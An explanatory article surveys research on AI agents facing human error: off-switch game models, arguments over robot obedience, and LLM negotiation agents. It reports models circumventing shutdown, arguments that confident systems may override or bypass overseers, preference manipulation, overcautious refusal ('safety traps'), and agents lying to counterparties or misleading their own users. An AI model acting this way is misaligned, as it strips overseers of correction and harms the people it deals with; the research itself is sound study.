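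| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient models built too fast and predicted people's actions badly. Imitation predicted those actions best but built too slowly, because its small mistakes accumulated. The piKL model came close to people on both measures.

Laidlaw and colleagues then paired each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the two efficient builders did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. A likely reason is that an assistant used to near-perfect builders infers too much from a misplaced block and has little practice with people who need help. The poor result for PPO suggests that adding randomness to efficient play doesn't produce a realistic human builder.

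In the study with real people, sixteen participants each built the same house alone, with an assistant trained with piKL, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with that expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants particularly liked how the piKL-trained assistant responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. The researchers did not test the assistants trained with efficient builders on people, so the evidence that they are worse partners comes from simulation.

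### Newer tests with people

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI cook for Overcooked without human data. It practised with other AI cooks saved at early, middle and late stages of training, so some were clumsy and some were skilled. It also practised in many different kitchens. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than five other AI cooks in two kitchens it had never seen, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

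The program formed an internal estimate of its partner's skill from the partner's play, and the researchers could read that estimate. In one position, when its AI partner was skilled, the program put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to help fill it. When the AI partner was clumsy, the program more often walked to another pot where its onion would complete a soup. With human partners, the skill estimates loosely matched the experience that participants reported, but the program predicted the movements of better players more accurately. A system may therefore have the most trouble predicting less skilled people, whose errors it most needs to anticipate.

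*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found, in a study with 40 people, that an AI cook works better with humans after practicing with varied, imperfect partners. This training needs no record of a particular person's past play, so it suits short encounters.

### Compensating for an error or profiting from it

Even with equally accurate predictions, an AI may compensate for a human's error in one game and take advantage of it in another, depending on its payoffs. The Overcooked program compensates because it loses points when its partner leaves a soup unfinished. A driver in Chicken who knows that the other driver is nervous can gain by going straight every time.

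In many games the AI can choose between a strategy that benefits both sides and one that benefits it at the other side's expense. In the five-move game, when the opponent plays Rock, the mixture of Spock and Scissors earns the player 0.7 and the opponent 0.3. If the player always plays Spock instead, the player earns 1.5 and the opponent loses 0.5. The total is 1 in both cases, so the player's additional 0.8 comes entirely from the opponent. RSRS switches to always playing Spock as soon as its confidence in the prediction passes 0.6, because it limits only the player's own losses. Safe equilibrium doesn't limit the opponent's losses either.

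A designer could require the player to leave the opponent with an average of at least 0. The player could then throw Spock 75% of the time and Scissors 25%. That would earn the player 1 and leave the opponent with 0, no worse than in equilibrium. The designer would still have to decide what the other side is entitled to.

Sharing the payoff removes the conflict only if the AI's training rewards it for the joint result. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make learning easier by rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

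## Deferring to or overriding a person who may err

An AI system acting for a principal may receive a mistaken instruction. Following it can harm the principal, but so can misjudging a sound instruction and ignoring it. The simplest mathematical model of this choice covers the order to stop.

### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the system has only a range of possible values and their probabilities. The system's goal is to get the person as much as possible, and it has three options:

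- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the system off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This can't be less than the average of U, the value of acting right away, because the person blocks only the harmful cases. It also can't be less than 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than either option, and it is strictly better whenever the system thinks U could be either positive or negative.

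*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time and then gains an average of 30, so asking is worth 18 on average.

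Asking Alice helps because her answer gives the system information about U. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. A system that is already certain of U learns nothing from her answer, so any chance that she errs gives it a reason not to wait.

### How human error and the system's uncertainty trade off

For a noisily rational person with error level β, the formula given earlier becomes

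P(allow) = 1 / [1 + exp(−U/β)]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the system's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is then

σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here C is the probability that the person overrules the system's best guess, and R measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U. The first term is the value of the information in the person's decision, and it grows with the system's uncertainty. The second term is the expected loss if the person overruled the system at random.

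Suppose μ is 10 and β is 5. Waiting gains about 3.3 points if σ is 20 but loses about 1 point if σ is 5, even though the person's reliability and the action's average value are the same in both cases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

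A designer could make a system defer more by programming it to be less certain than the evidence warrants. The researchers found that this makes the system less useful to the person, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the person is the only source of information in their model. A system with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself.

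### A worked example

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person misjudges it with probability e. Acting is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the system waits, the person allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

| Probability p that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
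|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

The limit on e is always 1 − p, the probability that the system would be wrong to act, so the system should wait only if the person makes fewer mistakes than it would alone. A confident system therefore has a reason to override almost anyone.

But p is the system's own estimate. If the system puts it at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6, and e is 0.2, the system acts and gets an average of 2, when it would have got 4 by waiting.

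Larger possible losses favour waiting. If a bad action caused a loss of 50 instead of 10, the limit on e at p = 0.9 would rise from 0.1 to about 0.36. When the possible loss is small, even a tiny error rate justifies overriding. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant does better to book without asking if her answer would be misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth thinks such a rate is realistic, because an assistant can mishear people and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

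### Two kinds of mistake

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat a person's blocking a good action and allowing a bad one as separate errors. They show that the system's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, the probability that the person allows a good action, and the probability that the person blocks a bad one. Their method works for any pattern of beliefs and errors, not only for normal distributions and noisy rationality.

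The difference matters in the worked example, where one overseer approves 95% of good actions but blocks only half of the bad ones, while a more cautious overseer blocks 95% of bad actions but approves only half of the good ones.

| Probability p that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for the lax overseer | Waiting for the cautious overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.05 | 4.45 |

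At p = 0.9, the system has a strong reason to bypass the cautious overseer but none to bypass the lax one, who rarely stops it. If the system is overconfident, it will bypass the person most likely to catch its mistakes.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues' model treats an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome, and that its system never learns what the person wants. In their own version, the system learns from the person's choices. They prove that if the person's reasoning is limited, the system will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the person's preferences, rather than producing a single best estimate as a standard neural network does.

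### The argument over obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots should sometimes disobey. They proved that obeying every order is the best policy only if the person giving the orders is rational. If the person is not, a robot with a correct model of them can do better by working out what they want and acting on that.

In one simulation, a person repeatedly ordered a robot to take one of ten actions. The actions differed in ten features, and the robot had to infer from the orders how much the person cared about each feature. At first it followed most orders, but as it learned more it followed only those that were best for the person. When the person made more errors, the robot could eventually gain more by disobeying, but it learned more slowly because the orders were less informative.

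These gains depended on the robot knowing which features mattered. When its model left some out, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, a travel assistant that compares trains only by price and speed will take it for a mistake when its principal chooses a slower, more expensive train because the station has a lift. Irrelevant extra features did less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

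The researchers therefore gave the robot a way to test its model. The robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked each one separately to see whether its model could explain the order as the person's best choice. A good model should nearly always pass this check. If the model failed too often, the robot kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

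In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game. He constructs cases in which a programming error in the system's model of human values removes its incentive to obey shutdown commands. He would prefer obedience to depend on something easier to check than this model, such as one small, verified piece of software. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as whether ignoring a mistaken person's shutdown command is a feature or a bug.

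Neth also argues that when people can give misleading answers, whether the system defers depends on its initial probabilities. The off-switch game was attractive because designers who couldn't specify exactly what people want could make the system uncertain about it and let it defer, but those probabilities are probably just as hard to specify. If they are strange enough, the system will treat a sensible refusal as a mistake.

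### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

An action is a mistake only in relation to what the person wants, and a system usually has to infer both the person's mistakes and their preferences from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

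They describe a person as a set of preferences combined with a "planner", which turns the preferences into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with at least three very different descriptions:

- The person plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person always makes the worst possible choice and wants the opposite of what they do.
- The person has no preferences and would act this way regardless.

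More observations don't help, because all three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these three are close to the simplest available, while a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably much more complex. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in that realistic account gives another description that is about as simple as the original and fits equally well.

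In a poker example, Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, two tens, a queen and a seven. Only an opponent with the other two tens can beat her. Bob bets as if he has them, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his confidence that he does have them. Both explanations fit her call, though they give her opposite goals.

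People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do so because they share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A system needs similar assumptions, and it can't get them from observation alone. One is noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually choose what is better for them.

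The error rate e in the worked example therefore can't be measured without assuming something about the person's goals. Someone who repeatedly declines to save for a pension may be short-sighted, or may need the money now. Benavoli and colleagues add that a person may be unable to rank some options, such as two jobs that are good in different ways. Someone forced to choose between them may pick one today and the other next week. A system that assumes the person has a definite preference will count at least one of those choices as an error.

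### When overriding benefits the system's own score

Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude from the case for disobedience that if a person makes mistakes, a system scored on how well that person's preferences are satisfied can raise its score by taking control of the person's decisions.

An AI system may gain by changing what the person wants. Suppose it can score 10 points by serving the person's present preferences. It could instead induce a new preference that is easy to satisfy, which would score 1,000 points by the new preference but only 5 by the old ones. If the system assigns a 1% chance that the new preference counts as genuine, the expected score is about 15 points, which is more than the 10 it would get by leaving the person's preferences alone. The system would make this choice because it maximizes an estimate that its own actions can influence, even if it had no desire for power.

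A reward for preventing harm can have a similar effect. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a guide dog and its handler. The handler can recognise a move that reaches the goal but can't tell which of the other moves are harmful, while the dog can. The dog gains a point for refusing a harmful order and loses one for refusing a harmless order. In most cases, the dog refuses harmful orders and obeys the rest, and the pair reach the goal if there is a safe route.

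But the pair can also enter what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of positions from which no safe move leads to the goal. There the dog can keep earning points by refusing harmful orders while the handler makes no progress toward the goal. If a move to the goal is available, the handler can avoid the trap by insisting on it, because the dog loses a point each time it refuses that move. In the model, the dog always knows which moves are harmful, but Hornig and Mirsky warn that real systems will sometimes get this wrong.

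### Refusing an order and resisting a stop

The case for refusing harmful orders is stronger than the case for resisting an order to stop. When a guide dog refuses to cross a road, its handler can still wait or try another crossing, but a system that disables its off switch removes the person's means of correcting it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that people must be able to have "the last word" in at least some situations because machines can be wrong too. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes that an agent's disobedience should be appropriate to its level of autonomy.

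Benavoli and colleagues propose giving absolute priority to an order to stop. The system would first compare its options by whether they obey the order, and would consider the task only when the options are equal in that respect, so no amount of confidence or expected benefit could justify resisting. If obeying were instead worth a fixed 1,000 points, the system would ignore the order for a task worth 1,001.

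This rule leads to worse results when the person is wrong. In the worked example, with p at 0.9 and e at 0.2, always accepting the person's decision scores an average of 1 point less than acting alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical methods of guaranteeing shutdown reduce performance considerably, and that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. The toddler in the car is an example. A designer who adopts the absolute rule still has to decide who may give the order.

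Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken, circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by adding an explanation of how to comply to the instruction.

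The models had been told to finish the problems, so these results are better evidence of confusion between conflicting instructions than of a judgement that the person had made a mistake. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a milder conflict, in which an agent does simple arithmetic itself even though its instructions require it to use a calculator. If the answer is right, the shortcut may look like good judgement. The paper recommends that developers state explicitly which instructions are binding and which are only advice.

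### Asking, warning and delaying

A system that doubts an instruction can usually do more than obey or override it. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation in which a robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative or refuse in four ways. In one scenario, a supervisor tells the robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can say that this would be unsafe and offer to fetch a dolly. People who read such scenarios rated refusals that included an alternative as the most trustworthy. In the simulation, forbidding the robot to carry out high-risk commands eliminated unsafe compliance, but training for safety tended to make robots too cautious.

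Asking again can be better than either overriding the person or accepting their first answer. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being good and the person errs 20% of the time. Acting alone is then worth 8, and accepting the first answer is worth 7. Asking again after a refusal, and dropping the action only if the person refuses twice, is worth 8.28, provided that the person's errors are independent. After one refusal, the system should still put the chance that the action is good at 69%. After two, that chance falls to 36%, so even a system that was confident at first should stop.

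People's errors are often not independent. Someone with a lasting misconception will give the same answer if asked twice, and so will someone with a good reason that the system doesn't know about. A system that keeps asking until the person agrees learns little from the agreement and may be wearing the person down.

A warning can help by telling the person something they don't know. If it reduced e from 0.2 to 0.05 in the same example, waiting would be worth 8.5 and the system would have no reason to override. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show why this matters even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files but doesn't know which version of the operating system the person is running. The person knows the version but not which one the code was written for. All four combinations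 are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the person does best by approving only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. If it can tell the person which code it has, the person can approve only the matching combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a system able to share everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational person. In some games, however, partial communication makes the best strategy less deferential.

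Asking, warning and delaying all take time. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* notes that checking every command makes a machine less efficient. In the worked example with p at 0.6 and e at 0.2, waiting is worth 4 and acting is worth 2, so consulting the person is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the value of waiting by less than 2.

### Reversible actions and corrections

If the person can easily undo an action, the system has less need to ask first. Suppose undoing a bad action reduces the loss from 10 points to 1. At p = 0.9, asking is then better only if e is below about 1%. Otherwise, the system can act and let the person correct it afterwards. Neth's example of an action that can't be undone, also from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A system that was confident enough might carry out the plan without asking.

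Corrections work only if the system understands them. People liked the building assistant in the AssistanceZero study partly because it understood their corrections, but a system that reads every action as an ordinary step towards a goal can fail to recognise one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) demonstrates this with a robot and a person who take turns placing blocks. The person wants a shape in which the next block must go at the side. The robot treats it as possible that the person wants a different shape, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

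A block at the side fits both shapes, so it is only weak evidence for the right one. If the robot initially gives the right shape a probability of b, placing a block there raises the probability to

2b / (1 + b)

At b = 0.3, the result is 46%, and the robot completes the wrong shape. If the robot initially assigns the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, the person cannot stop it with the next block, however rational it assumes the person to be.

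Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person places each block partly to show what they want. Someone who wanted the second shape would then put the next block on top, so a block at the side clearly indicates the first. They proved that this lets the robot identify the goal in one step in games where each goal has its own distinguishing action. Other researchers have questioned whether the approach is safe with people who aren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still makes the robot more responsive to what the person does, but they tested it only in simulated block-building.

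## Negotiation agents

An AI system that bargains for its principal also deals with a counterparty, whose mistakes may make the principal money. The counterparty may not know what others charge or may concede too soon. Companies already use such agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions Walmart, which uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions a bot that haggles with customers of the clothes shop ASOS.

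### Reservation prices, outside options and anchors

A reservation price is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. It depends on the outside option, which is the best alternative if the talks fail. A buyer who values a bicycle at 100 has no reason to pay more than 80 if another shop sells the same one for 80.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the zone of possible agreement as the range between the two reservation prices. Its width is the surplus, the total amount the two sides can gain by trading. If a house seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, the surplus is $10,000. A price of $228,000 gives $3,000 of it to the seller and $7,000 to the buyer. Each side knows only its own reservation price, so neither knows how wide the zone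 is or whether it exists.

Anchoring is the tendency of the first number mentioned to pull the final price towards it. Psychologists have found it in people, and *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the correlation between the opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since a seller with high costs might sensibly open high. But the models often opened at the same round number, such as 50, across a range of seller costs, so the opening price revealed little about the cost.

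### A buyer who may not have checked

Suppose an item costs a seller 60 and a buyer values it at 100. A rival charges 80, so an informed buyer pays at most 80. Let q be the probability that the buyer hasn't checked the rival's price and would accept 95.

| Seller's plan | Gain if the buyer has checked | Gain if the buyer has not | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask 95 and refuse to go lower | 0 | 35 | 35q |
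| Ask 95, then offer 80 if the buyer refuses | 20 | 35 | 20 + 15q |

Asking 80 gains 20 for certain. Asking 95 and holding firm is better only if 35q is greater than 20, so q must exceed 4/7, or about 57%.

The seller's risk in this calculation is the lost sale, worth 20. That measure of risk leaves out the 15 that the uninformed buyer loses by not buying from the rival, which counts only as extra profit for the seller. A loss limit like those in poker would restrict how often the seller gambles on 95, but not how much the buyer loses. The buyer may not notice the loss, because paying 95 for something worth 100 still feels like a gain.

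A designer could make the seller's agent count the buyer's loss. If the agent counts each unit the buyer loses as half a unit lost by the seller, asking 95 is worthwhile only when q exceeds 73%. If it counts each as a full unit, asking 95 is never worthwhile.

The last row of the table shows why sellers so often start high. If the seller can come down to 80 after a refusal, opening at 95 is better whenever q is above 0, even if the seller knows nothing about the individual buyer. But an informed buyer may walk out on hearing 95. At q = 20%, the high opening still pays as long as fewer than about 19% of informed buyers walk out.

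Bergemann and colleagues saw this strategy succeed in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded, which won it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals as a buyer.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025, in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. Each of the 69 volunteers received $100 and told Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

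Anthropic ran three more markets alongside it for comparison. In two of the four markets, each volunteer's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one. The volunteers did not know this.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

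The volunteers hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results, 17 preferred the set of deals that Opus had made and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The volunteers were colleagues trading cheap items and may have cared less about a few dollars than someone selling a car would. Still, they had no simple way to discover whether their own agent was the weaker one, unlike the buyer in the pricing example, who can look up a rival's price.

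Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which nine models, acting as buyers and suppliers, bargained over a quantity and a payment. A model's capability did not reliably predict its share of the surplus. Between two OpenAI models, the more capable one took the larger share, but Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% when selling to other companies' models. How patient the instructions told each agent to be mattered far more, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental settings produced. A principal may therefore gain little by asking its agent to be tough, and much more by changing what the agent believes it loses by waiting.

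The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. An automatic profit check would catch such contracts. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) recommends introducing negotiation agents in stages, first only to advise and later to adjust prices within limits people set.

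### Knowing what the other side wants

Unlike a poker program, which calculates its response directly from its opponent model, a language model has to turn what it knows into a series of offers. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that it often fails to do so. They had Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, play both the buyer and the seller of a car and negotiate ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each side's result on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is that side's ideal deal.

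| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited. The seller showed no sign of a gain, and its slight decline could be due to chance. The model had understood the list, since about 70% of the priorities that an informed buyer attributed to the other side in its written reasoning were correct halfway through a negotiation. Sellers used their knowledge mainly to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for enough in return. The final price was much more closely related to the opening price than to how much either side cared about price.

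Cosentino and colleagues then had the model state, before each offer, what it would give and what it would ask for in exchange. The deals became no more efficient, and when both sides were informed, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. An agent like this would be generous to the other side, but it represents its principal poorly.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in the house sale described above. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, the middle of the zone. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, typically settled between $225,000 and $228,500, at or near the seller's minimum. When selling, several of them revealed that minimum early, against instructions.

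The models' deals also didn't reflect bargaining power. Pairs of GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000, the best possible price for the seller, whether the buyer had a good outside option and plenty of time or neither. These were small models even in 2025, and a model's deals with its own copy can't show how it would do against a person. Bergemann and colleagues' tournament is better evidence of what stronger models can do.

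### People bargaining against AI

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In an exercise about the price of a property, the students captured 39.7% of the surplus and GPT-5 60.3%. In a job negotiation with several terms, for which the students had just received special coaching, they captured 53.8%, but this lead was too small to be reliable.

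The students were always the sellers in the property exercise, so their role may explain part of the gap. But they knew more about bargaining than most customers do, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5. Only a few years earlier, the AI was the easier party to exploit. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), a model selling a car accepted buyers' false claims about defects and gave discounts it had been told not to give. When one buyer falsely claimed that the model had made an error, it gave that buyer a large sum of money and kept the car.

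People also treat an AI counterparty differently from a human one. In a laboratory experiment, Fu and colleagues had participants take turns proposing how to divide 100 points, which lost value with each refusal. Participants offered less to a GPT-based agent than to another person. When the agent's earnings could go to another participant, people accepted its unfair offers more readily, but their own offers did not become significantly more generous.

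Fu and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Shen and Jin, in which people facing an algorithm adjusted their counteroffers less than people facing a human. Those facing the algorithm assumed that its price was more accurate and better informed, and the effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds. A buyer who thinks this way might assume that an AI seller's price of 95 is the market price and not check the rival.

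People can also get less from a negotiation when an AI represents them. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three, in which any two members could agree on how to divide 12 points. Every player was human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less per round. The gap was nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out of deals. A principal represented by an AI may therefore need an agent that bargains firmly just to get an ordinary share.

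### When the user is present

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models to test whether an agent behaves differently when its user takes part. In some, the agent had only written instructions. In others, it could consult a user, played by another language model, who had to approve the deal.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average and generally conceded in smaller steps. They also misbehaved towards the counterparty more often, in 5.5% of negotiations compared with 2.6%. One threatened to turn to other buyers when there were none. But most of the increase came from misstatements about the negotiation itself, such as how far an offer had moved, and these may have resulted from confusion.

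Agents with a user also overstated how firm the user's preferences were. The share of negotiations in which an agent presented a flexible preference as a firm condition rose from about 3% to 17%. In one case, the user had called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterparty it was non-negotiable.

Agents also misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of negotiations. One agent pushed its user to accept a deal by saying that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

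When the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but much of the misconduct remained. Misconduct was almost uncorrelated with earnings, so on this evidence a principal would lose little by forbidding it.

Zhu and colleagues found that when models bargained with each other, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to do slightly better. An increase of one standard deviation in how much more an agent lied than its opponent was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the surplus. Agents often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, for example, was 50% in those negotiations and 23% in those with several terms. A likely reason is that claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Both research teams used language models to identify the misconduct, so the rates are less certain than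 the prices.

### Effort for the principal and fairness to the counterparty

The case for hard bargaining starts from ordinary practice. Few people expect a shop to advertise its rivals' lower prices, or a house buyer to reveal how much they can afford. Each side looks after its own interests and can check the market or walk away.

An agent also owes its principal real effort. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarizes the duties in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard American legal reference. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority, keep the principal's confidences, and deal candidly and diligently. A seller's agent that volunteered the rival's price of 80 would give away its principal's money. If the counterparty is a large company with a better agent, restraint would only enrich the stronger side.

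An agent's loyalty determines whose interests it represents, but not which methods it may use. People accept hard bargaining largely because the other side can protect itself, and deception takes that protection away. For example, if a seller's agent falsely says that a rival has sold out, the buyer has less reason to check with the rival.

Unequal skill also weakens the protection. The volunteers with weaker agents in Project Deal could have refused a bad deal only if they had known it was bad. The gap in skill could widen if companies use specialized software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with purpose-built bargaining programs in a simulated freight market. The models lost to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. They were fairly small open models, so the result is weak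 evidence about today's best models, but a customer with a general assistant could face a similar mismatch.

A seller's AI agent that negotiates privately with each buyer may be able to charge the least informed buyers more. Suppose ten buyers want the item in the pricing example and three of them haven't checked. A seller who must post one price for everybody earns 200 by asking 80 and only 105 by asking 95, because the seven informed buyers won't pay 95. The seller therefore posts 80, and the three uninformed buyers get that price too. An agent that can tell from buyers' questions who hasn't checked can charge those three 95 and the rest 80, for a total of 245. The three uninformed buyers pay all of the extra 45. An AI agent could do this to millions of customers a day, where a salesperson can do it to only a few.

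### Withholding, exploiting and creating a misunderstanding

A seller's agent could get 95 from an uninformed buyer in several ways:

- It withholds information if it asks 95 and doesn't mention the rival.
- It exploits a misunderstanding if the buyer remarks that nobody sells the item for less than 100, and the agent, knowing better, says nothing and takes the 95.
- It creates a misunderstanding if it tells the buyer that the rival has sold out.

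Withholding information is the easiest to defend, because the buyer can still look up the rival's price and the agent may have a duty to keep its principal's information private. The defence is weaker if the buyer can't find the information elsewhere, for example when only the seller knows about a defect.

When the buyer voices a mistaken belief, the seller no longer has to rely on q, because the agent can see the error and knows roughly what it will cost the buyer. Silence is more defensible if the error is about the market than about the deal itself. A buyer who wrongly thinks the price includes delivery is agreeing to something the seller isn't offering, and a correction would only state the seller's own terms.

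A seller that creates a misunderstanding changes the probability it was supposed to estimate. If 40% of buyers haven't checked, asking 95 is worth 14 on average, and the seller does better to ask 80. If a lie raises the share who will pay 95 to 70%, asking 95 is worth 24.5. After lying, the seller can't reply that the buyer should have known better, and it may also have broken legal or company rules on manipulation.

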